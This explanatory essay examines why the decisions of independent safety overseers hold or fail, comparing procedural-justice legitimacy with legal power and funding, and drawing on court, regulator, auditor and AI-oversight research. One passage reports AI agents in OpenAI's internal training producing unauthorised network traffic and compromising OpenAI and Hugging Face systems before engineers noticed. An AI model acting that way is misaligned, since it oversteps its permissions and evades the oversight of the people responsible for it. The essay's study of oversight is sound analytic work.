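# The perceived legitimacy of independent safety overseers and their capacity to act

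## What legitimacy is and when an intervention holds

Independent safety overseers are people or bodies outside an organisation's management who check its dangerous decisions and can sometimes stop them. They include research ethics boards, bank supervisors, independent company directors, and the trusts, committees and outside evaluators that oversee AI companies. Even their lawful decisions do not always last. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days. By contrast, when the US Supreme Court settled a disputed presidential election in *Bush v. Gore* in December 2000, people complied quickly and the Court's standing suffered no measurable loss (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*).

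There are two competing explanations for such differences. One, associated with the law and psychology professor Tom Tyler, is that a decision holds when the people it binds believe the decider had the right to make it. The other gives more weight to legal power and independent funding, meaning who can remove whom and who pays. Much of the evidence comes from courts because they have long had to make unpopular decisions without an army or a budget of their own. A safety board at a young company differs greatly from a supreme court, so the comparison needs care.

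### Two senses of legitimacy

An overseer has normative legitimacy if its authority meets some standard of justification, such as constitutional law or democratic consent. It has perceived legitimacy if those affected believe it has the right to decide, whether or not that belief is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* makes the same distinction, using the terms "normative" and "descriptive". It adds that most writers now consider the older practice of applying the idea only to states too narrow.

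An overseer can have either perceived or actual legitimacy without the other. Employees may be sure that a scrupulous inspector works for a competitor, or they may all trust a charlatan. Perceived legitimacy is the one to measure when asking whether a decision will hold, since employees who threaten to resign act on what they believe. The normative question of whether an overseer deserves trust still matters, because if belief makes decisions hold, it will also make bad decisions hold.

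Organisational researchers use a slightly wider notion of legitimacy. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review of 1,299 publications and conference papers, defines it as the "perceived appropriateness of an organization to a social system". The review separates legitimacy from reputation, which is about being liked or favoured. For example, people can dislike a tax office without doubting its right to bill them.

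### Why people accept an overseer

The standard typology comes from the sociologist Mark Suchman, whose *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on approval of what the body is and does, and cognitive legitimacy on the body being so familiar that people take it for granted. Managers at a chemical plant, for example, may accept a safety inspector because her signature lowers the insurance premium (pragmatic), because they think it right that somebody with no stake in output should check the valves (moral), or because it has never occurred to them that a plant could run without an inspector (cognitive). Deephouse and colleagues keep these three and add a regulatory criterion, conformity with formal rules.

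These differences matter most when the inspector orders a shutdown. Pragmatic support is then at its weakest, because the order harms people who supported her for their own benefit. Moral support can survive if the order looks principled. Taken-for-granted support is the most durable, because nobody questions whether she should have the power. Deephouse and colleagues make a related point that a food company that passes a formal inspection has less secure standing than one nobody thinks to inspect, because a company under active evaluation can fail the next inspection. New overseers are at a disadvantage because a committee that a company set up two years ago, for example, has not had time to become taken for granted.

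People may also doubt a new body because they are not used to seeing that kind of organisation do the task. *Beyond Validity Cues*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes a private firm running a public vaccination centre. Residents may wonder whether a firm is the right kind of organisation for this, even if the service is competent and the procedures are rigorous. An evaluator of AI systems could face the same doubt even if it has excellent staff and sound methods.

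### Support for a decision and support for the decider

The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, approval of an institution's recent actions, from diffuse support, goodwill that survives disagreement with a particular decision. Pan and colleagues quote the usual description of diffuse support as a "reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will". A patient who is furious that a regulator refused to license a drug has low specific support, but her diffuse support is intact if she still thinks the regulator, and not the manufacturer, should make such decisions. Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, compare diffuse support to following a sports team, where a defeat hurts but most fans do not change teams over it. Fans may change teams after enough losing seasons, particularly if they come to think the owners have stopped trying.

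Researchers dispute how separate the two are. One school, led by the political scientist James Gibson, treats them as largely independent and holds that a general commitment to the rule of law restores diffuse support after an unwelcome ruling. Others think people update their trust in the Supreme Court according to how far its rulings are from their own views, or whether the rulings look fair or merely political. Davis and Hitt side with a version of Easton's original idea, in which irritation over single decisions accumulates and eventually reduces diffuse support. In their surveys, Republicans consistently show more diffuse support for the Court than Democrats do, which was not the historical pattern. They attribute this to a lopsided run of rulings. For several decades after the civil rights era, by contrast, the Court's rulings favoured each party only now and then, so neither had reason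 to see itself as the permanent loser.

A court disappoints different people from one case to the next, but an overseer attached to a single company disappoints the same managers and investors every time it objects, and it rarely has anything to give them in return. If Davis and Hitt are right that disappointments accumulate, such an overseer should lose goodwill among insiders (the staff, managers and investors of the organisation it oversees) faster than a court would.

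An overseer's legitimacy is tested only when people dislike its decision. People who wanted the outcome would have accepted it whoever decided, so their compliance is not evidence of the overseer's legitimacy. A company that praises its safety board after five approvals therefore gives outsiders little evidence of the board's legitimacy. People also often have no considered view of an institution. In the psychological model that Deephouse and colleagues review, people accept institutions passively until a shock makes them reassess, and an unwelcome veto is such a shock. A favourable poll taken before any serious dispute may therefore be a poor predictor of how people will respond during one.

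People who lose a dispute sometimes obey the decision because they respect whoever made it, and sometimes because they fear a penalty or have nowhere else to go. After *Bush v. Gore*, for example, there was no higher court. The most informative cases for telling whether respect or power explains obedience are therefore respected bodies with few powers and resented bodies with strong ones.

### Who is judging, and what they look at

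Different groups judge an overseer's legitimacy, and each can act on its judgment in different ways. The public can vote, complain or take its business elsewhere. Staff can resign or quietly work around an order, and investors can withhold money. Politicians can rewrite the overseer's mandate or change its budget. Other experts in the field decide whether its findings count as competent work. These powers are so unequal that a single approval figure for an overseer means little. An overseer supported by 70 per cent of the public but only 5 per cent of the engineers who must carry out its orders will have trouble enforcing them.

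The audiences also respond to different things. Deephouse and colleagues cite research by Lamin and Zaheer on companies accused of using sweatshops, in which the general public and Wall Street reacted differently to the same kinds of defence. Highly defensive replies slowed the companies' recovery with the public. For an overseer, four qualities come up repeatedly: expertise, independence, fair procedure and record. These can conflict. Appointing a former industry engineer may reassure staff that the board understands the product but persuade everyone else that the industry has captured the board.

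Organisational scholars distinguish a performance challenge (the body does its job badly) from a value challenge (the job should not exist, or a different body should do it). A better technical report can answer the complaint that an evaluator missed a flaw, but it will not persuade a critic who thinks no unelected body should be able to delay a product.

### Capacity to act

An overseer can be widely seen as legitimate and still be unable to act. Capacity to act means having the information, formal authority, independence, time and will to intervene while it still matters. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, lists all of these except the will to intervene. It defines control as an effective capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action "while intervention can still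 alter the outcome". The paper argues from theory and fifty historical mechanisms, including the football referee and ship quarantine, but does not test its list. Three of its four authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The list is still useful as a checklist because an overseer can lack any one item while having the others.

Overseers who lack the information to intervene tend to lack the time as well. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in the company's internal training and evaluations. Although the engineers had full access, they grasped the traffic's wider significance only after an audit in July, about two months later. In the meantime, the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

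Formal authority consists of the powers that a law, charter or contract grants an overseer, such as a veto, the removal of executives or the right to publish. An overseer is structurally independent to the degree that the party it oversees does not choose, pay or remove it. Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce structural independence to two questions, who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. They cite as a warning the auditor Arthur Andersen, which took millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before both firms collapsed. NASA breaks independence into more specific requirements. Software whose failure could kill astronauts must be checked by a team with its own technical staff, managers and budget.

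The same paper's account of Credit Suisse supports adding the will to act to the list. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over the bank, used many of them and expressed concern for years. It never used the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Some of the failure may have been a lack of authority, since FINMA said afterwards that its toolkit needed strengthening. Rosenbacke and colleagues list accountability instead of will; a person with something to lose by staying silent is more likely to speak. Perceived legitimacy plausibly affects will too, because an overseer that expects open defiance has a reason not to use its strongest power.

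### Three tests for an intervention

An intervention holds if the organisation obeys it, nobody soon reverses it, and the overseer keeps its post and its powers. An intervention can meet one of these conditions and fail another. On 20 June 1947, President Harry Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley bill, a major labour law. The House of Representatives overrode him the same day by 331 votes to 83, and the Senate followed on 23 June by 68 to 25. The veto was lawful but lasted only three days, although Truman stayed in office and won the next election.

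An intervention holds only if the organisation actually obeys it. Organisations can adopt a rule on paper and carry on as before, which institutional theorists call decoupling, so a signed promise to pause a project is weaker evidence of obedience than an idle production line. "Soon" also needs judgement, because the reason a company resumes a launch matters as well as the timing. An intervention that delays a launch by a month has succeeded if the company resumes because the overseer's concern has been examined and answered, but has failed if it resumes because the overseer's allies gave way.

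The survival test is easy to overlook. Bradley and Siegel (2026) argue that the US Supreme Court controls neither armed force nor public money, so presidents and states can successfully defy it and Congress can punish it. They conclude that it has two central tasks, preserving the rule of law and protecting itself. The Court has become less popular, but Davis and Hitt judge that its remaining support is probably enough to prevent reforms such as term limits or extra justices. An office can also survive but lose its powers. For four centuries the Catholic Church employed a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. In 1983 John Paul II stripped the office of its power, and the Church then made saints faster than ever.

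None of the tests measures whether the overseer was right. An overseer can also pass the survival test for decades by never annoying anyone, which is one reason to be wary of survival as the most obvious measure of its strength.

### Why counting vetoes misleads

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) explains why the obvious measure, how often the overseer says no, fails. In the paper's basic model, a proposer makes an offer and a second party accepts or vetoes it. A veto leaves the status quo in place. Each side wants an outcome as close as possible to its own ideal and knows what the other wants.

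For example, a scale from 0 to 10 could measure how widely a company releases a risky product. The release now stands at 0, the managers want 10 and the overseer wants 4. The overseer will accept anything up to 8, because 8 is as far from its ideal as 0 is. (In general, with the status quo at *q* and the overseer's ideal at a higher point *p*, the limit is 2*p* − *q*.) The managers know this, so they propose 8 and get it. The overseer's power to veto has lowered the outcome from 10 to 8 without being used.

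If a third party, such as the main investors, can overrule the veto and their ideal is 6, they prefer anything up to 12 to the status quo, so they would back the managers' full 10. The overseer sees that a veto would be futile and signs. The count of vetoes is again zero, but this time the veto gave the overseer no influence. We therefore can't tell from an absence of vetoes whether an overseer is powerful or helpless.

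Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* argues that vetoes occur when Congress miscalculates what the president will accept, or when both sides gamble on an override attempt. Presidents issued 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, against only about 2 per cent of all enactments, but the rate reached as much as 20 per cent for very important laws under divided government. Raw totals can also overstate the importance of vetoes. Most of Grover Cleveland's 304 first-term vetoes struck down benefits for individual veterans who did not qualify, and one of Truman's concerned relief for the guardian of a single child. Congress sometimes sends up a bill in the hope of a veto, to make the president look extreme before an election.

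Overseers sometimes avoid conflict themselves. Courts, for example, sometimes postpone contentious questions. *Analyzing Avoidance* (Delaney, 2016) gives the usual justification, which is that delay puts off rulings that might threaten the court's viability and gives politics time to settle the matter. *The Determinants of Judicial Review* (Schroeder, 2017) models a milder form, in which judges who fear that a government will ignore them soften their rulings, but only up to a point. An overseer that behaves this way will have a good record of being obeyed because it makes only the demands it expects to be met.

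Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge than count stops, noting that frequent stops may mean either a vigilant supervisor or weak control earlier in the process. Their measure is better, but it still misses the proposals that managers never wrote down because they knew they would be rejected. Cameron faces the same problem in studying the presidency, where nobody can say how much the veto tempers legislation overall because every president has one. Some safety overseers, however, can forbid while others can only advise, so researchers can compare what managers bring to each kind.

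## The view that perceived legitimacy makes decisions hold

Overseers see only a small part of what the people they oversee do. An inspector who spends a day at a nursing home cannot know how the night shift will behave next month. Penalties deter people only when they expect somebody to notice, so an overseer who relies on penalties alone needs many inspectors. Staff who think the inspector has the right to decide, however, have a reason to follow her instructions after she leaves. On this view, decisions hold mainly because people see the overseer as legitimate, and relying on force instead is expensive.

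CPHLR's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023), a paper from a US centre for public health law research, introduces Tyler's theory with the psychologist Kurt Lewin's formula B = f(P, E), in which behaviour (B) depends on the person (P) and the environment (E). A bigger fine changes only the environment, whereas a belief that one ought to obey is part of the person and so remains when no inspector is present.

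### Tyler's model

Tyler's theory concerns procedural justice, meaning how fairly an authority reaches a decision and treats people, regardless of the outcome. Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law*, divides the argument into three questions, about compliance, legitimacy and fairness. In his account, people comply mainly because of their own moral standards and their sense that the authority's demand is legitimate. Whether a demand seems legitimate depends above all on the fairness of the procedure behind it. People judge a procedure fair largely for reasons unconnected with winning, such as having had a say.

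In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler lists four things that people usually look for in an authority. They want a chance to give their side before it decides. They want it to be neutral, relying on facts and applying its rules consistently. They want it to be courteous and respect their rights. They also want to believe that its motives are good, that it has considered their needs and is being honest with them. Similar lists often include decision quality, meaning that the authority does what it must to get the answer right.

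Suppose the inspector at the chemical plant orders a shutdown. She has listened to the manager's objections, used the same pressure limit as at the plant down the road, been polite and explained her concerns truthfully. According to the model, he is likely to conclude that the decision was hers to make, even though he loses a week's production, and he will keep the line idle when nobody is checking. Tyler adds that fair procedures also lead people to see a decision as closer to their own moral values, which gives them a second reason to comply.

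Tyler's best illustration is Chicago traffic court, where judges commonly dismissed the case of anyone who appeared in person, on the theory that the trip was punishment enough. The drivers paid nothing and had no record, yet Tyler consistently found them angry, because they had come with evidence and wanted somebody to rule on it.

If the model is right, an overseer can do more than its formal powers suggest. Tyler reports that people from different social and ideological groups disagree about which outcomes are fair but largely agree about what makes a procedure fair. An overseer standing between managers who want to launch a product and a public that fears it could therefore persuade both that its procedure was fair, even when no decision would satisfy both. Tyler also warns that extra enforcement powers can backfire in a country suspicious of government, because intrusive policing may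 itself reduce legitimacy.

### The Chicago panel study

The main evidence in Tyler's book comes from two rounds of telephone interviews with Chicago residents. In the spring of 1984, interviewers spoke to a random sample of 1,575 people for about 25 minutes each, and a year later they interviewed a random subset of 804 again. To study the effect of personal experience, Tyler used only people with a real stake in their contact with the police or courts, which excluded jurors, for example. That left 652 people in the first round and 291 in the second.

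Legitimacy and personal morality each predicted compliance independently of the perceived risk of punishment. Morality had the strongest influence, followed by legitimacy and then risk. Tyler considers the weak influence of risk typical, and cites a review by Robert MacCoun in which people's estimates of their chances of being caught and punished explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. Sunshine and Tyler's *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support* reports two later surveys in New York, which again found that legitimacy mattered for the police.

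The order of the three influences matters for safety overseers because their legitimacy is tested only when engineers see nothing wrong with what the overseers forbid. In those cases, the engineers lack the strongest motive to comply.

Hamilton admired the data because most earlier work had used narrower samples, such as undergraduates in laboratories, and because following the same people over time helps to establish what came first. But she cautioned that Tyler's causal models "are theories, not facts", because other models might fit the same data equally well. She thought the panel analyses, which used the most complex models and the smallest samples, most needed replication. The data came from telephone interviews, so compliance here means what people said about their own conduct.

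Hamilton also questioned how widely the theory applies. Tyler himself noted that revolutionary leaders tend to talk about who gets what and rarely about procedure. She suspected that fair procedures can hold off discontent with a government only until people run short of food, when the freedom to complain about the shortage is no longer much comfort. A driver contesting a parking ticket has little enough at stake to care about manners, but an investor who stands to lose a billion dollars from a delayed launch may, like people short of food, be preoccupied with the outcome.

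### Gibson and the Supreme Court's store of goodwill

Courts are a higher-stakes test of the theory. James Gibson argues that they build their reservoir of diffuse support because people learn allegiance to them early in life, and judicial symbols such as the robe and the raised bench later reinforce it. According to the abstract of one of his articles, published by his university, WashU, displeasure with a ruling usually does negligible harm to the Supreme Court because these symbols accompany every ruling. Gibson expects support to recover after an unwelcome ruling. Political scientists call this recovery values-based regeneration because it comes from people's commitment to democratic values.

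The Court's standing after *Bush v. Gore* fits this account well. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2003), in *The Supreme Court and the US Presidential Election of 2000*, surveyed Americans in early 2001 and found that support for the Court had largely held up, even among African Americans, who had voted overwhelmingly for the losing candidate. Views of the ruling did correlate with views of the Court. This could be because the ruling changed people's support for the Court, or because their existing support influenced how they judged the ruling. The goodwill account depends on the second explanation being mostly right.

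*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 ruling that ended the federal right to abortion, damaged support for the Court much more. In Gibson's data, public disapproval was 63 per cent, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, tracked the share of Americans who gave no supportive answer to any of three questions about the Court as an institution. That share was 31.5 per cent in July 2020, 31.4 per cent that December and 25.5 per cent in March 2021. It reached 45.0 per cent in July 2022, just after the ruling. By February 2023 it was 40.7 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant.

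Support for the Court can therefore fall, and it had not recovered after half a year. Gibson still sees some signs of recovery. Among the 919 people in the 2023 analysis, support for the rule of law was the strongest predictor of support for the Court, and adding three measures of democratic values raised the share of variation that his model explained from 26 to 44 per cent. Opinions of *Dobbs* had become less important. The coefficient for how much more those opinions mattered among people who had followed the case fell from 0.43 in 2022 to 0.15 in 2023. The evidence for recovery is indirect. No survey measured democratic values straight after the ruling, so nobody knows whether their link with support for the Court weakened and then recovered. Each survey also questioned different people.

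Gibson had two explanations for why this ruling did damage when others had not: many people hold their views on abortion as moral convictions, and the Court had moved well to the right since 2020. A safety overseer, such as an AI company's safety committee, would face such a shock without the protection a court gets from people learning to revere it in childhood.

*Dobbs* is better evidence about goodwill than about obedience, because the ruling required very little obedience. It allowed states to ban abortion, and states that wanted to did so. On the goodwill account, the harm to the Court would come later, when it next had to order a hostile government to do something.

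### Nursing homes

Managers can resent treatment they think is unfair and pass that resentment on, so fairness can matter to companies even if they respond to it differently from individuals. The head of a US nursing-home trade association told researchers that an owner who thinks a fine is unfair will take the money out of the food or medical budget and blame the bureaucrats for the way patients then suffer. In such a case, the regulator collects the fine but fails to protect patients.

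*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) reports the first quantitative test of the theory on organisations. The Australian government had begun taking over nursing-home inspection from the states in 1987, with 31 new standards on matters from health care to privacy and fire safety. Teams of at least two inspectors visited each home for an average of 6.5 hours, rated it on every standard and then discussed the ratings with the staff. The researchers had ratings for 410 homes, 341 of which were inspected a second time, mostly 18 to 20 months later. They could therefore test whether homes whose directors thought the inspectors fair went on to meet more standards.

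The directors' attitudes followed Tyler's theory closely. Directors whose homes scored badly were hardly less satisfied with the regulatory system than those whose homes scored well. Satisfaction correlated at only 0.01 with the home's score on the first inspection and 0.15 with its score on the second, but at 0.54 with a combined measure of fairness.

Perceived fairness did not clearly predict their conduct, however. In the 192 homes with usable data, each extra point on the ten-point fairness scale went with an improvement of 0.15 of a standard, with a standard error of 0.20, so the true effect could easily be zero. Fear of sanctions did not clearly predict improvement either (0.01, with a standard error of 0.02). The only component of fairness that did was control, the directors' sense that the inspectors had listened to them and that what they told the inspectors had made a difference.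 Praise from inspectors also had a clear effect, at 0.62 of a standard per point. An inspection team one standard deviation above average in its use of praise would see about 1.5 more standards met out of 31.

Makkai and Braithwaite doubt that directors with more influence talked the inspectors into better marks, because independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.96. A more serious difficulty is that the researchers asked directors about fairness after the second inspection, so a director whose home had just improved may have looked back on the inspectors more kindly. Makkai and Braithwaite called for experiments to settle the direction of causation. They also pointed out that Australian directors already respected their inspectors, so other parts of fairness could matter more where regulators are less popular.

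Other work on the same homes supports the broader claim that threats are not enough. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, found some sign that directors who expected inspectors to detect violations complied more, but no sign that the likelihood or severity of punishment mattered. Braithwaite (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, found that compliance improved more where there was a perception of trust between inspectors and managers. Organisations can accept even a severe sanction if they keep some control over it. A New Jersey inspector explained that homes rarely appeal against a ban on new admissions because the ban ends as soon as they fix the problem.

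This effect depends on direct contact between the overseer and the people it oversees. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues gave managers hypothetical situations involving corporate offences and found that fairness and legitimacy mattered only to managers who dealt directly with the regulator. An overseer that speaks only to the chief executive may therefore win over only the chief executive, and not the engineers who have to carry out its orders.

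### Tax collectors, and people who doubt the law

Tax is a harder case, because people have money at stake and often think they have done nothing wrong. During the 1990s tens of thousands of Australians invested in mass-marketed schemes with generous tax breaks. In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office told them that they had abused the system and demanded the tax, and a large number refused to pay. Murphy interviewed 29 of the investors for *Procedural justice and tax compliance* and found that many had defied the office because they thought it had handled the matter unfairly. The office had ample legal power, but for a time that was not enough to make them pay. Murphy's *The role of trust in nurturing compliance*, which draws on a survey of 2,292 taxpayers accused of avoidance, similarly concludes that threats cost more than persuasion and sometimes fail.

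These investors doubted the rule as well as the authority enforcing it. In *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009) surveyed people about taxation, social security and policing. In all three areas, fair treatment was more strongly associated with compliance among people who questioned the law's legitimacy than among those who accepted it. This may be partly because people who accept a law mostly obey it already, so fair treatment has less to add.

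This is the most encouraging result for new safety overseers, because many insiders will doubt that anyone outside management should be able to delay a product. Even if they never change their minds, the overseer may gain their compliance by listening to them and explaining its reasons.

### Where credentials fit

In Tyler's model, a doctorate or a certificate of independence matters only as evidence about things people cannot see for themselves. A product manager usually cannot check whether an evaluator's analysis is correct, so he treats her expertise as a sign of decision quality. He cannot see her motives either, so he infers that they are good if she does not work for a competitor or depend on his company for her salary. He cannot tell from either credential whether she will listen to him or treat him with respect. A distinguished and entirely independent panel could therefore still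 provoke defiance if it announced its verdict by email.

The nursing-home study gives some reason to think that expertise is the weaker signal. Directors' agreement with the inspectors' ratings, the study's measure of decision accuracy, correlated at 0.08 with their satisfaction, compared with 0.46 for respect for rights and 0.44 for control. But the directors agreed with an average of 28.5 ratings out of 31, so there was little disagreement to measure, and Makkai and Braithwaite warn that the result may be an artefact of how they measured accuracy. The study provides even less evidence about independence, because its question on impartiality covered bias over race, sex, age and the like, but not who paid the inspectors. Survey experiments on expert panels test credentials more directly, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter applies related reasoning to whole regulators in his theory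 of agency reputation.

### Nagin and Telep's objection

In 2017, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep disputed the widely held view that studies had shown that procedural justice, in this case fair treatment by the police, makes citizens more law-abiding and so reduces crime. Nagin and Telep (2020) reviewed the newer evidence in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* and reached a similar conclusion.

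They object that correlation does not establish cause. Most studies ask people how fair an authority is, how legitimate it is and how well they obey it, and find that the answers are correlated. A cautious, law-abiding person may answer all three questions favourably even if none of the three affects the others. People who break rules may be treated more roughly as a result, or may call the police unfair to excuse themselves. Even if believing an authority is fair does make people obey it, training officials to behave fairly may not change what people believe.

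Defenders can point to studies that follow people over time. Tyler cites a 1997 study by Raymond Paternoster and colleagues in which people who felt that the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law during the next six months, with no officer present for most of that time. This order of events makes it less likely that the later conduct caused the earlier impression. However, cautious, law-abiding people might have both got on well with the officers and stayed out of trouble anyway.

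A better reply is that safety overseers need less from the theory than police chiefs do. Nagin and Telep are most sceptical about crimes such as assault and theft, which nearly everyone considers wrong whatever the law says. They still expect some benefits from respectful treatment, with indirect support from research on police body cameras, and they value it for its own sake. An overseer needs a few dozen managers and engineers, whom it meets regularly, to accept a particular decision about a rule they may regard as a technicality. Those are roughly the conditions in which Rorie and colleagues found that fairness mattered and in which Murphy, Tyler and Curtis found it most strongly linked to compliance, although both studies also relied on surveys. The nursing-home study, which used official ratings instead of self-reports, supports a narrower version of the theory, in which being heard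 matters and general fairness may not.

Fair treatment might also lead to compliance without legitimacy. Murphy, Bradford and Jackson (2016) surveyed 359 tax offenders in three waves for *Motivating compliance behavior among offenders*. They note that earlier research supports two routes from fairness to compliance. Fair treatment can increase the authority's legitimacy, or it can work through social identity by showing people that they belong to the group the authority represents. The difference could matter to an overseer in a crisis. Managers who cooperate because they feel they are on the same side as the overseer may not have accepted its right to overrule them, and a veto is likely to end that feeling.

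## The view that legal power and independent funding matter more

On this view, an overseer's interventions hold mainly because it has legal powers and because someone other than its subject appoints and pays it, and what insiders think of it matters much less. For example, a plant manager who despises the safety inspector will still stop the line if she can have his electricity cut off, but he may keep it running despite a letter from an inspector he admires if writing letters is all she can do.

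The strongest version of this view is that an overseer's reputation comes from its power. People get used to a body that reliably gets its way and eventually stop questioning it. A manager may find it unthinkable to run a chemical plant without an inspector only because the law has never allowed it. If so, where surveys find that people who respect an authority also obey it, the obedience may have led to the respect. Three arguments support the view, and a field experiment in India tests part of it.

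### The cost of defiance

The simplest argument concerns what people lose by obeying and by refusing.

1. An unwelcome order costs the people who obey it something, such as a delayed launch.
2. They will accept that loss only if defying the overseer, or getting out of its reach, would cost them more.
3. When a lot of money is at stake, respect for the overseer adds little to the cost of defiance.
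4. So an overseer's orders hold to the extent that it can make both defiance and escape expensive.

Tyler would reject the second premise, because he thinks people often obey simply because they believe they should. The evidence from Australian nursing homes also casts some doubt on it, since directors' fear of sanctions did not clearly predict whether their homes improved. Defenders can reply that many overseers do not need to catch offenders, because they control a permission the organisation needs. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the rocket and the person who says it need not persuade anyone. They write that at most AI companies, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

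Companies can often escape an overseer more easily than they can defy one. A company that dislikes its financial auditor's opinion can hire another auditor, and *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites research showing that clients are more likely to switch after a critical report. In that market, a disagreement may hurt the auditor more than the company.

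### Respected overseers without powers

An overseer's good name can also benefit the organisation it oversees. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then decouple them from the real work. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, found something similar among US employers. Many responded to vague civil-rights law by setting up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and judges came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. This is symbolic compliance. The same reasoning applies to overseers:

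1. An organisation gains credibility by submitting to an overseer that outsiders respect.
2. If the overseer cannot compel anything, the organisation gains that credibility whether or not it changes its conduct.
3. Changing its conduct would be expensive.
4. So it will tend to accept the credibility and change little.

In *Outsider Oversight*, a survey of audit systems in many industries, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) see this danger in environmental and social ratings of companies. The ratings cover so many vaguely defined subjects that a certificate can become "cheap talk". A company may not even need the respected body's cooperation. The facial-recognition firm Clearview AI advertised its product as fully accurate for all demographic groups according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the main complaint against the firm, which was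 how it had obtained its pictures of people's faces. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has made a related criticism of Meta's Oversight Board.

The second premise is the weak point, because a respected overseer with no power to compel can still threaten to resign or to publish what it knows, which would withdraw the credibility it gave the company. The threat works only if outsiders can find out what happened. Raji and colleagues note that companies can use nondisclosure agreements to keep an auditor's findings secret, so even this modest influence depends on a contractual right to publish.

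### How a paid overseer drifts

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an internal watchdog, the Professional Standards Group, to hold the firm's auditors to the highest standards of accuracy and independence. On the Enron account, the firm's most senior people overruled the group's recommendations. Moore and colleagues think conscious corruption is the exception, and that most compromised professionals have no idea how compromised they are. They call the process moral seduction.

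1. People with a stake in a conclusion find the evidence for it more convincing, and do not notice that they are doing so.
2. An overseer has a stake in pleasing whoever chooses or pays it.
3. So if its subject chooses or pays it, its judgments will drift towards the subject's interests while it sincerely believes them to be impartial.

The drift can happen in small steps. In one year an auditor lets through an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. The next year the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit, and by the fourth the two are hiding it together. The auditor's role makes this easier, because an auditor only has to approve the client's accounts, and people are more willing to approve someone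 else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

Experiments support the idea that conflicts of interest can bias people without their realizing it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party easily swayed people's judgments, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* put a hypothetical case to eighty experienced auditors from international accounting firms and found them unintentionally reluctant to issue a warning to investors. However, the auditors feared that a warning would push the client into bankruptcy, and that fear may have had nothing to do with fees.

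The evidence from real audits is more limited. Moore and colleagues concede that the evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse is only indirect. Studies conflict on whether consulting fees bias auditors, although services other than auditing brought the major accounting firms 70 per cent of their profits by 1999.

If the argument is right, perceived legitimacy is a poor guide to whether an overseer is doing its job. In 2000 the chairman of an accountants' committee told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". He may well have meant it, and people tend to be convinced by sincerity. Insiders also have good reason to like an overseer that has come to side with them, so high approval among managers could be a sign that it has lost its independence.

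Reforms aimed at appearances can make matters worse by raising confidence in overseers without making them more independent. Moore and colleagues think much of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, had this effect. For example, it required the lead audit partner to rotate every five years but let the firm keep the client indefinitely. In AI, the leading companies still largely decide who tests their systems and who pays, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

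### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions during 2009 and 2010.

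The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, so the plant could not dismiss or reward him. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the least accurate quarter of auditors receiving 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half receiving 52,500.

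Auditors at the remaining plants, which were still under the old system, reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. The auditors also reported 73 per cent of particle readings as just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost around 40,000 to carry out properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors had probably skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

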